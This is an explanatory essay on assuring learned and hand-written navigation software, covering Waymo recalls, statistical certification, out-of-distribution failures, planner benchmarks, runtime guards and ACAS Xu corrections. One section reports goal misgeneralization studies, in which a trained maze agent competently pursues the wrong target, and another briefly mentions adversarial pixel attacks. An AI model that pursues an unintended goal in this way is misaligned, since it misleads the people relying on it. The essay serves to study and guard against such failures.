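In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

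The correction may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The fault had existed for about two months before the correction was complete, while the period afterwards was almost a year, with more cars on the road. But the later violations show that the correction did not end the problem, whether they had the same cause or a different one. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, though police don't see every violation.

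A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below one in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation, all with the same software.

### What survives an update

When programmers change hand-written code, they can do an impact analysis, tracing which other parts of the program use the changed part. They then repeat the reviews, proofs and tests for everything the change can affect. If the rest of the program behaves exactly as before, its operating record still counts.

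Suppose a robot has made a million trips without a crash, and an update changes code that runs on only 1% of trips. On the other 99%, the robot does exactly what it did before. The developers then send the new version on 3,000 trips that use the changed code, again without a crash:

```
crashes outside the changed code:  3/1,000,000      =  0.3 per 100,000 trips
crashes in the changed code:       1% * 3/3,000     =  1.0 per 100,000 trips
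total:                                                 1.3 per 100,000 trips
```

Adding two 95% limits gives a total that holds with at least 90% confidence. Without the impact analysis, the developers would have to start again and make about 230,000 trips to support the same limit at 95% confidence.

Impact analysis can miss effects, for example when the new code takes longer to run and delays everything after it. The school-bus fault also came from an interaction between a new prediction method and an existing feature. Engineers who traced where the predictions were used should have found that feature, but they would still have needed to test it with a stopped school bus. The recall notice doesn't specify whether the prediction method was a trained network or hand-written code.

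Retraining a network can change every weight, and so its output for any input, as Julian and colleagues found with ACAS Xu. Retraining could therefore usually affect any trip, whereas the software update can't affect 99% of them, so the old network's operating record no longer gives an upper limit on the new network's failure rate.

Developers can reduce this problem by dividing the task among several networks. The ACAS Xu system has 45, so retraining one leaves the other 44 unchanged. But one encounter can involve several networks, and if the retrained one gives a different advisory, the inputs to the others change.

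Developers can also run recorded inputs through the old and new networks and examine every difference in their outputs. This helps find new mistakes, but the recordings show only the situations that followed the old network's decisions. If the new one brakes earlier, the vehicle will soon be in a situation the recordings don't cover.

When software changes, proofs are easier to replace than operating experience. After retraining an ACAS Xu network, engineers can run a verifier on the new weights and often get an answer within seconds, but nobody can drive another 271 million miles for every release.

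### A proposal to certify networks by sampling

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate that developers could renew after every update. A public authority would set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then test the network on random samples and receive a certificate if the upper limit on its failure rate is low enough.

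The testing method, RoMA, starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest score for a wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score too high. An extension called gRoMA averages the results for many images and adds a safety margin.

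Levy and Perl illustrate this with an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians, and they adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. Hoeffding's inequality, which supplies the safety margin, requires this many images for a margin `m` at 99% confidence:

`n = ln(100) / (2m²)`

A margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take a computer about 73,000 years to test at a million per second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, but the rule of three, adjusted to 99% confidence, would still require 4.6 billion independent images without a failure.

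The bell curve doesn't solve this problem, because a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle, where a sample of ordinary size contains no scores. The result therefore depends on assuming that the curve keeps its shape that far out. In one comparison with exact counts, RoMA's estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the error is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion target.

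The certificate would also omit some of the most important failures. gRoMA starts only with images that the network classifies correctly, so a pedestrian whom the network misses in an unaltered photo isn't counted as a failure. Levy and Perl exclude unfamiliar kinds of input, and they warn that sampling may miss a small but dangerous region. They also set their limit per hour, while the method measures failures per image, and a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour.

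The paper presents the braking system as a proof of concept and leaves the certification of a real one to future work. It also argues that formal verification can't handle networks with more than a few thousand neurons, but results from recent verification competitions contradict this.

The proposal is more convincing for modest targets. A margin of one percentage point requires only about 23,000 images, and a regulator could check the result without seeing the network's weights. Repeating the test after each update would also avoid relying on an earlier network's record. Levy and Perl suggest that developers retrain a network on the disturbances that made it fail and then test it again. The second test would need new images.

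## How each kind of navigator fails on unfamiliar inputs

Test scores and operating records show how a system handled the kinds of input it has already received. An out-of-distribution input is one that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce, such as a flooded road for a network trained in a dry city. Hand-written code has no training data, but its programmers designed it for certain conditions, and a vehicle can encounter others.

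### Many networks fit the same examples

Imagine a robot that has to find its charging station in a corridor 25 metres long. In every training example, the station stands at the far end. A very small network calculates where to drive:

`target = w × station + (1 − w) × end`

Here `station` and `end` are the positions of the charging station and the far end, and `w` is the network's only weight. In training, both positions are 25, so the target is 25 for every value of `w`. The loss is therefore always zero, so training leaves the weight at its random starting value.

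Then somebody moves the station to the 5-metre mark. If `w` is 1, the robot drives to the station. If `w` is 0, it drives past the station to the far end, and if `w` is 0.5, it stops at 15 metres, where there is nothing.

Testing on examples from the same corridor would not have revealed the difference, because all these networks have exactly zero error on them. A network with millions of weights usually has far more ways to fit its training data, and nobody can list them all.

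### Changed inputs, changed rules and attacks

Sometimes the inputs change but the correct behavior doesn't. Snow may hide the lane markings, but a car should still stay in its lane. Likewise, the robot's task is still to reach the charging station after it has been moved. Developers can usually improve performance by collecting examples of the new conditions, if they know what those are.

The rules of the task can also change while the inputs look the same. Most American states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but German law forbids it unless a sign allows it. A network trained in Texas could recognise everything at a German junction correctly and still turn illegally. Programmers could correct hand-written code by changing one rule, but they would normally have to retrain the network on new examples.

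An attacker can also craft an input to cause a mistake. The attack algorithms in the coverage experiments did this by changing pixels slightly. Random testing almost never produces such images, so a network can have a very low error rate on ordinary photos and still be easy to attack. Proofs of local robustness cover small changes of this kind, but not snow or a different traffic law.

### The cheese in the corner

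Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment much like the one with the charging station. They used reinforcement learning to train a network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. In reinforcement learning, the training program rewards good outcomes instead of supplying the correct move at each step. The network received a picture of the maze and earned a reward when the mouse reached the cheese, which was always in the upper right corner.

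The team then put the cheese in random places. The mouse still found its way around the walls, but it went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the mouse would get stuck or wander about. They call it goal misgeneralization, and their definition has two parts:

```
the reward in the new environment is low, and
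p_agent(path) > p_device(path)
```

The second line compares two explanations of the path the mouse took. `p_agent` is the probability of that path if the program is pursuing some reward, not necessarily the intended one, and `p_device` is its probability if the program is arbitrary and has no goal. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't require the network to want anything.

A vehicle that drives competently to the wrong place can be more dangerous than one that gets stuck, because a stuck vehicle is easy to notice and can't get far.

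To correct this, the team varied the training mazes by placing the cheese at random within a square region in the corner and enlarging the region step by step from 1 to 16. The network then performed better with the cheese anywhere in the maze, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In the video game CoinRun, the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. Moving it to a random place in just 2% of the training levels, a much smaller change, greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it.

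These remedies are easy to apply for someone who knows which coincidence to break. The researchers knew because they had created it themselves. Developers of a driving network would have to find such coincidences in millions of recorded scenes.

Sometimes the training data doesn't determine which answer is right. In another maze, the team trained the network to reach a yellow diagonal line, which didn't show whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Researchers still use the original maze to study remedies; *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, rebuilds it.

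### Finding the goal in code and in a network

A hand-written maze solver could look like this:

```
goal  = position_of(cheese)
route = shortest_path(maze, mouse, goal)
```

A careless programmer might have written `goal = top_right_corner` instead. That version would solve every training maze and then fail much as the network did. But anyone who reads the code can see the mistake, and correcting it takes one line. (On a real road, finding the position of the "cheese" may itself require a network.)

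In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the equivalent of the `goal` variable in one of the maze networks. The network had 3.5 million parameters and had been trained on mazes with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region in the corner. The team selected 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside that region and the mouse had to choose at some point between the paths to the cheese and to the corner.

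The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so the network did not simply head for the corner. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the team allowed for the length of the path. The rule "go to the cheese if it looks close, otherwise go towards the corner" describes the behaviour better than either goal alone, but it is only approximate.

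Mini and colleagues then examined the 128 channels that the network produces about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of them, high values appeared where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these values, the team replaced them with values from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

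The team could steer the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to 5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze, though the team could not target every part this way. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the team did not find.

The team also calculated how the presence of cheese changed the network's internal values. Subtracting this difference from those values made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. These experiments show that people can recover part of a network's goal, but doing so took a research team, while a reader could find the hand-written solver's whole goal in one line of its code.

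### Hand-written and learned planners on the same roads

Driving simulators allow a more direct comparison. nuPlan combines a simulator with 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) uses nuPlan to compare hand-written and learned planners in 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. The planners received exact positions for everything around them, so the comparison does not test perception.

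The simplest hand-written planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is over twenty years old. It follows the centre of the lane and calculates its acceleration from one formula:

`acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)`

Here `v` is the car's speed, `v₀` its target speed, `s` the gap to the vehicle ahead and `s*` a safety margin. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration `a` and the exponent `δ`. Suppose `a` is 1 m/s², `δ` is 4, the car's speed is 10 m/s, its target speed is 15 m/s and the margin is 15 m. With a gap of 30 m, the car accelerates at about 0.55 m/s². If the gap shrinks to 15 m, it slows gently, at about 0.2 m/s².

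Dauner and colleagues extended this model into a planner called PDM-Closed:

```
find the lane centre along the route
predict that everyone else keeps their present speed and direction
make 15 candidate plans (5 target speeds x 3 sideways positions)
simulate each for 4 seconds
score each for safety, progress and comfort
follow the best one, but brake hard if it would lead
   to a collision within 2 seconds
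```

nuPlan gives each planner a score from 0 to 100, and causing a collision usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero. In one mode, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and in the other they react to the planner's car. PDM-Closed scored 93 and 92 in the two modes, and plain IDM scored 76 and 77. The best of the learned planners scored 73 and 72.

The learned planners were much better at predicting what the human driver had done. A small network called PDM-Open scored 86 on that test, against 42 for PDM-Closed, but only 50 and 54 when it had to drive. Networks that copy human drivers learn from recordings in which the car is nearly always where a competent driver would put it. A small steering error moves the car slightly outside those positions, where the network has fewer examples to draw on and may make a larger error. In one scenario, PDM-Open eventually drove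 off the road this way. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, reports that neither adding artificial variation to the data nor training in the simulator fully solved the problem.

A learned planner's own mistakes can lead it to unfamiliar inputs, even on an ordinary road. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) applies the same formula wherever the car is.

However, the benchmark favoured PDM-Closed in some ways. PDM-Closed chose its plans with a scoring function that closely resembled the one nuPlan used to mark them. The reacting vehicles used IDM, the model PDM-Closed was built on. The human driver's own route scored only 80 when the simulator replayed it among these vehicles, so a high score is not the same as good driving. The test scenarios came from the same data collection as the training scenarios, and Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that they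 did not test new towns or new types of scenario.

### Rare scenarios

A year later, *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) tested planners on new types of scenario. Its benchmark, interPlan, modifies nuPlan recordings to create 80 difficult cases, including construction zones, accident sites, pedestrians who step into the road, and lane changes in heavy traffic. The planners had not been trained on these cases.

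PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner, scored 92 on ordinary scenarios but only 42 on unfamiliar ones. It still beat every learned planner, the best of which scored 25. No planner could drive safely through the whole set of unfamiliar scenarios.

The two kinds of planner tended to fail differently. PDM-Closed, which is hand-written, has no code for changing lanes. In the 30 scenarios that called for a lane change, it never reached the correct lane, but it also never left the road or collided, which earned it 62 points. GameFormer, a learned planner, left the drivable area in 70% of these scenarios, and PDM-Open, also learned, collided in 57%. Anyone who had read a description of PDM-Closed could have predicted that it would fail to change lanes, but it would be much harder to predict where GameFormer would drive off the road.

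Hand-written planners also had dangerous failures. PDM-Closed did worse than plain IDM when pedestrians stepped into the road, partly because it evaluated speeds over only the next two seconds. In two scenarios, a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that two-second range. In another, the car swerved past the pedestrians at high speed when it should have waited.

### Has the ranking changed?

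*CaRL* (2025) describes a planner trained by reinforcement learning that outscored the hand-written PDM-Closed on ordinary nuPlan scenarios. It scored 93.87 and 93.12 in the two test modes, about a point more than PDM-Closed in each. According to the paper, it was the first purely learned planner to win in both. Its developers had adjusted the reward to match nuPlan's scoring and trained it on a billion samples, so it was designed around that scoring, as PDM-Closed was. Some newer learned planners still score lower than PDM-Closed, including the one in *CarPLAN* (2026), which reports 91.4 and 84.6.

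In the comparison in *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026), a hand-written planner is still ahead of the learned ones on interPlan. *RAD-LAD* introduces RAD, a planner that can change lanes, looks for a new route at every step, and relaxes some traffic rules when something blocks the road. It also introduces LAD, a learned planner based on a small language model, and combines the two.

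| Planner | Type | interPlan score |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | Hand-written | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 42 |
| RAD | Hand-written, with some recorded manoeuvres | 72 |
| DTPP | Learned | 25 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 25 |
| LAD | Learned | 40 |
| RAD-LAD | Combined | 74 |

High scores on ordinary scenarios can be a misleading guide to how a planner handles unusual ones. *FlowDrive* (2025) lists Diffusion Planner's score as almost 90 on ordinary scenarios with recorded traffic, but 25 on interPlan, a benchmark of unusual scenarios.

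Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many supposedly hard scenarios only required the ability to change lanes. Adding that ability to the planner, along with the other changes, raised the score by 30 points. But they already knew how PDM-Closed failed on interPlan and designed RAD to correct those failures. RAD's score of 72 therefore shows that people can extend hand-written code to situations they know about, but it is weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought of.

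*Shift & Drift* (2026) set a harder test by running planners in unfamiliar cities without adapting them first. PDM-Closed's scores fell from about 92 to between 48 and 50, with individual cities ranging from 25 to 84. In one crowded right turn, PDM-Closed hit pedestrians while CaRL gave way. In another scene, CaRL used the opposite lane to get around parked vehicles, while most of the other planners failed to overtake. In the densest traffic, every planner failed. These scenes don't show which planner is better overall, but the drop in PDM-Closed's score is strong evidence against the idea that rules generalise better simply because they are rules.

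The ranking also depends on how the simulator controls other vehicles. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM traffic with learned drivers, and hand-written planners scored lower. The scoring may also bias the ranking against hand-written planners. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that parts of nuPlan's score reward staying close to the recorded human route, which penalizes planners that drive well but differently.

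Learned planners have caught up with hand-written ones in ordinary simulated traffic, but the evidence for rare situations is mixed. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) still call planners trained on ordinary driving data brittle when other vehicles cut in aggressively or block the road. They train their own planner against simulated vehicles that learn to create these situations.

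The BARN Challenge tests navigation on real robots. Teams try to get a small wheeled robot through narrow obstacle courses as fast as possible without touching anything. After the first contest, the organisers wrote in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022) that the task was "far from being a solved problem". Their report on the 2023 contest, which has the same title, described more robust systems that still had trouble with extreme clutter and higher speeds. By the 2024 contest, teams had adopted more machine learning and converged on a few common practices. Each team entered its own complete system, so the results can't show whether hand-written code or a trained network caused a success or a crash.

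### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

The same difficulty arises with driverless taxis, which mix networks and code. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

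The car had detected the hazard, so the failure was in how the system responded. The faulty response could have come from a network or from hand-written code, and the cause field in the filing is blank.

Waymo first restricted where and when its cars drive, which narrowed the system's operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. Such restrictions can take effect within hours, but they protect the cars only if Waymo can predict where floods will occur. The company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

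A second recall that spring concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars recognise and respond to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The filing attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a decision problem, in which the car recognises the zone but gives it too little weight, and the second is a perception problem. The filing doesn't give the number of cars with each problem, and it again leaves the cause blank.

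Waymo addressed both possibilities by updating the software on 3,871 vehicles to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight, and slow down when the car might be in one. It began the updates on 16 June and started resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

Developers can list a condition such as a road closure and still overlook a particular version of it, as with the white trailer against a bright sky. The measures Waymo took after the Phoenix events did not prevent the Bay Area events.

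### The helicopter over featureless sand

Hand-written navigation software failed on Mars in conditions it wasn't designed for. NASA's helicopter Ingenuity estimated its movement with a downward-facing camera. The software tracked distinctive features, such as pebbles, from one image to the next and used their shift to calculate how far the helicopter had moved. Engineers had designed the software for flat ground with plenty of texture.

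On its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, Ingenuity flew over steep sand ripples with almost no distinctive features. NASA reported in December 2024 that the navigation system could no longer find enough features about 20 seconds after take-off. In the most likely sequence of events, the resulting errors made the helicopter touch down with too much sideways speed. It hit the slope of a ripple and tilted, and the sudden movement broke its rotor blades, so it never flew again.

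Ingenuity had already flown 71 times on a mission originally planned for up to five flights, but most of those flights tested its navigation over textured ground.

As with Ariane 5, engineers could trace the failure to one assumption, here that the ground has enough texture. A program can easily detect this condition by counting the features it is tracking, and raise an alarm when there are too few. But a helicopter already flying over sand still needs another way to measure its movement.

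### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Nobody can write down all the assumptions a neural network relies on, so engineers often add an out-of-distribution detector. This program scores how familiar each input looks and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

The simplest detector uses the network's own confidence. A classifier produces a raw score `z` for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

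`confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + ...)`

Suppose the classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist. Raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 for one image give 98% confidence in "car", and scores of 2, 1 and 0 for another give 67%. With a 90% threshold, the detector accepts the first image and rejects the second. But a network can also be very confident about an image unlike any in its training data, just as `w` = 0 in the corridor would send the robot to the wrong place with high confidence.

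Softmax also discards information. Raw scores of 12, 8 and 7 give the same 98% as 5, 1 and 0, because only the differences between scores matter. The energy score keeps the overall level:

`familiarity = ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + ...)`

It gives about 12 for the higher set of scores and 5 for the lower one. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal values are from those it produces for the training images.

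Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then count how many unfamiliar images also pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) with a classifier of small colour photos and six collections of unfamiliar images. On average, 51% of the unfamiliar images passed the confidence test and 33% passed the energy test. Newer detectors are better, but their error rate still depends heavily on how closely the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones.

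False alarms are also a problem. If a camera takes ten images a second and the detector rejects 5% of familiar ones, it raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. Suppose one image in 1,000 is really unfamiliar and the detector catches 67% of those:

```
out of 100,000 images:
   unfamiliar:     100, of which the detector rejects     67
   familiar:    99,900, of which the detector rejects  4,995
share of alarms that are justified:  67 / 5,062 = 1.3%
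```

If a car stopped every time its detector flagged an image as unfamiliar, it would hardly move. If the detector flags fewer images, it misses more unfamiliar ones. Combining several images can help, but neighbouring images are so similar that the detector often makes the same mistake on all of them.

Better engineering can reduce these errors, but there is a theoretical limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no algorithm trained only on familiar examples can always get close to the best possible detector, however many examples it is given.

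Suppose a few of a company's training images show twilight, and the company sends its cars to one of two new cities. In the first city, the unfamiliar images all show snow, so the best detector accepts twilight images. In the second, nearly all the unfamiliar images show new kinds of vehicle at twilight, and the poor light makes them look the same as the training images, so the best detector rejects twilight images. Because the training data is identical in both cases, whatever an algorithm learns from it to do with twilight images will be wrong in one of the cities, and collecting more images of the same kind won't help.

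Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable under some conditions, such as when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the detector is flexible enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are far too many to sample. Engineers can make the problem easier by restricting which unfamiliar inputs may occur, but they then need evidence that the restriction holds on the road.

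Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images could miss a change in traffic rules. The red light at the German junction may look just like the ones in Texas, in which case the detector would not flag it.

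## Guarding a trained network with hand-written checks

Besides detecting unfamiliar inputs, engineers can add a runtime guard, a simpler component that checks the network's output while the vehicle is operating and can override it. Engineers usually call this approach runtime assurance, and a handbook on AI from ECSS (2024), the standards body for European spaceflight, uses the term "safety cage". If the guard works correctly, the vehicle can be safe even though nobody has verified the network.

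### The Simplex design

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha (2001) proposed "using simplicity to control complexity" and questioned many engineers' belief that a system becomes more robust if it contains several differently built programs. In Simplex, a capable but unverified controller normally steers the vehicle, and a simple, verified controller serves as a fallback. Switching logic checks each command from the capable controller and, if needed, switches to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple algorithm while gaining the features of the capable one.

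Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They run the fast program first, but allow it only to rearrange the items, not to change, add or delete any. A short check then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

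A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because engineers often can't say which command is the correct one. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead. Let `R` be a set of safe states from which the fallback can keep the vehicle safe and inside `R`. The guard then works like this:

```
every cycle:
   predict every state the vehicle could be in
      after one cycle of the network's command
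   if all of these states are in R:   carry out the command
   else:                              switch to the fallback
```

If the vehicle starts in `R`, it never leaves. A command that passes the check leads to another state in `R`. If a command fails the check, the vehicle is still in `R`, so the fallback can take over. The guard has to check one cycle ahead because the fallback may not be able to recover a vehicle that has already left `R`. For a robot that only has to avoid an obstacle ahead, the braking rule could serve as the guard, with full braking as the fallback.

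Instead of a neural network, the unverified part can be another kind of controller, or even a person. Sha's main example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex flight controller developed for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the Boeing 747's, which engineers had used for over 25 years. While the complex controller is in use, the aircraft should stay in conditions where the secondary one could keep it stable. In some hospital pumps, the unverified part is the patient, who can press a button for more painkiller. The pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

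### What engineers have to prove

The Simplex argument holds only if engineers can show four things:

- The guard's prediction includes every state that the vehicle could really reach, and the guard accepts a command only if all of those states are in `R`.
- From every state in `R`, the fallback keeps the vehicle safe and in `R`.
- The switch happens in time. If it takes 0.3 seconds, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels another 3 m before the fallback acts, and the prediction has to include those 3 m.
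- Faults in the network can't affect the guard or the fallback, for example by overwriting their memory or using up their processor time.

Engineers who guard a network with hand-written checks don't have to prove anything about the network itself. They can retrain the network every week, and the safety argument still holds as long as the vehicle, the guard and the fallback stay the same. This is a big advantage over relying on an operating record, which loses most of its value after retraining.

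The guard doesn't make a bad network useful. If the network keeps issuing dangerous commands, the fallback does most of the driving, and the vehicle performs no better than it would without a network.

Finding the right conditions to check can be hard when the network estimates something, such as a position, and other software turns the estimate into a command. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) describes a way to derive them. Engineers model the system, replacing the network with a simple description of what it might output, such as a worst case. They then use a model checker, a program that searches the model's possible states, to help work out which outputs keep the whole system safe. The guard checks the real network's outputs against these conditions.

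### A taxiing aircraft with a camera network

Boeing developed a network called TaxiNet that steers an aircraft on the ground. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and at what angle it is pointing. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

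*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a guard that engineers at the avionics firm Collins Aerospace and their partners built for a Boeing taxiing system of this kind. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline without using the network. One adds up velocity readings from satellite navigation, another finds the painted line in camera images with conventional image processing, and the third adds up accelerations from motion sensors. A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager compares the aircraft's present and predicted positions with the safety limits and commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct.

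The slow command is there to avoid unnecessary stops. An invented example shows why it helps. Suppose the aircraft is heading towards the runway edge at an angle of 10 degrees, the guard runs once per second, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 2 m/s². If the angle stays the same, the sideways distance that the aircraft covers before it stops is

`sin(10°) × (v × 1 + v²/(2 × 2))`

This comes to 4.2 m at 8 m/s and 1.4 m at 4 m/s. Halving the speed lets the aircraft get much closer to the edge before it has to stop, and gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates.

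To test the guard, the team deliberately trained networks on limited data. One was trained only on morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations, the guard intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the design can catch this kind of fault, but a few demonstrations with deliberately introduced faults can't show how often it would miss one.

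Cofer also asks more generally whether engineers can always build monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because the aircraft can find its position in other ways and can usually stop, which it can't do in flight. The team planned to include a conventional avoidance function alongside the network in a later demonstration of collision avoidance.

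### The Safety Net: storing the network's mistakes

If engineers already know the right answer for every input, they can find all the network's mistakes before the flight and store the corrections. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), built such a system, which they call a Safety Net, for simplified open-source versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. The horizontal version advises turns and the vertical version advises climbs and descents. The method has two parts:

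```
before the flight:
   for every grid point in the reference table:
      run the network
      if its advisory differs from the table's:
         store the point and the table's advisory

during the flight, once a second:
   round the present state to the nearest grid point
   if that point is stored:   use the stored advisory
   else:                      use the network's advisory
```

The team trained the networks on the whole table, to pick the best advisory instead of reproducing the scores of all the advisories. For small networks, this typically reduced the share of points that needed correcting by a factor of at least ten. The final systems had these sizes:

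| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks were wrong at about 7,500 grid points in the horizontal system and 810,000 in the vertical one. After correction, both systems match their tables at every grid point. A less accurate network would need a longer list of corrections, making the system larger, but the corrected answers would still match the table. Each answer takes less than 0.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the system needs only one per second.

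It's less clear that these two systems need a network. A plain table that stores the best advisory for each grid point in one byte would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets. Each stored correction takes 200 to 300 bytes, partly because it includes the coordinates of its grid point. A plain table doesn't need coordinates, because an entry's position identifies its point. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. But packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the vertical system's plain table to about 17 MiB.

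Networks might save more space in the full systems. The team estimates that full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for one horizontal network now, but warns against treating its sizes as estimates for a certified product. Even then, the exact yes-or-no graphs by Boniol and colleagues are an alternative, needing less than 3 MB per table. Boniol and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 65 MB for a network with a Safety Net, with one input held fixed.

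### What happens between the grid points

An aircraft in flight is almost never exactly at a grid point, so the Safety Net rounds its state to the nearest one. The system is guaranteed to return the table's advisory for that point, but this doesn't show that the advisory is right for the aircraft's real position.

The difference can be large. The horizontal system has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, that is a sideways error of nearly 1,600 feet, about three times the horizontal distance that counts as a near mid-air collision. Christensen and colleagues note that the original table-based systems interpolate between grid points instead of rounding, and they leave guarantees between those points to future work.

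Rounding does make checking much easier. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed rounding the inputs of the ACAS Xu networks to a grid that includes the table's points. Engineers can then verify a network by running it on every rounded input, without a specialised verifier. Doing this on the aircraft's own hardware and software also covers the rounding errors in the network's arithmetic, which make some proofs about networks unreliable.

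An earlier version of the Safety Net, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021), covers the space between the grid points. It divides the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. A verifier then calculates which advisories the network could give anywhere in a box. The box passes if

`advisories the network can give in the box ⊆ advisories the table gives at its corners`

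For example, if the table gives "clear of conflict" at some corners of a box and "weak left" at the others, the network may give either of these anywhere in the box, but never a right turn. For every box that fails, the system stores the table's entries and uses them in flight.

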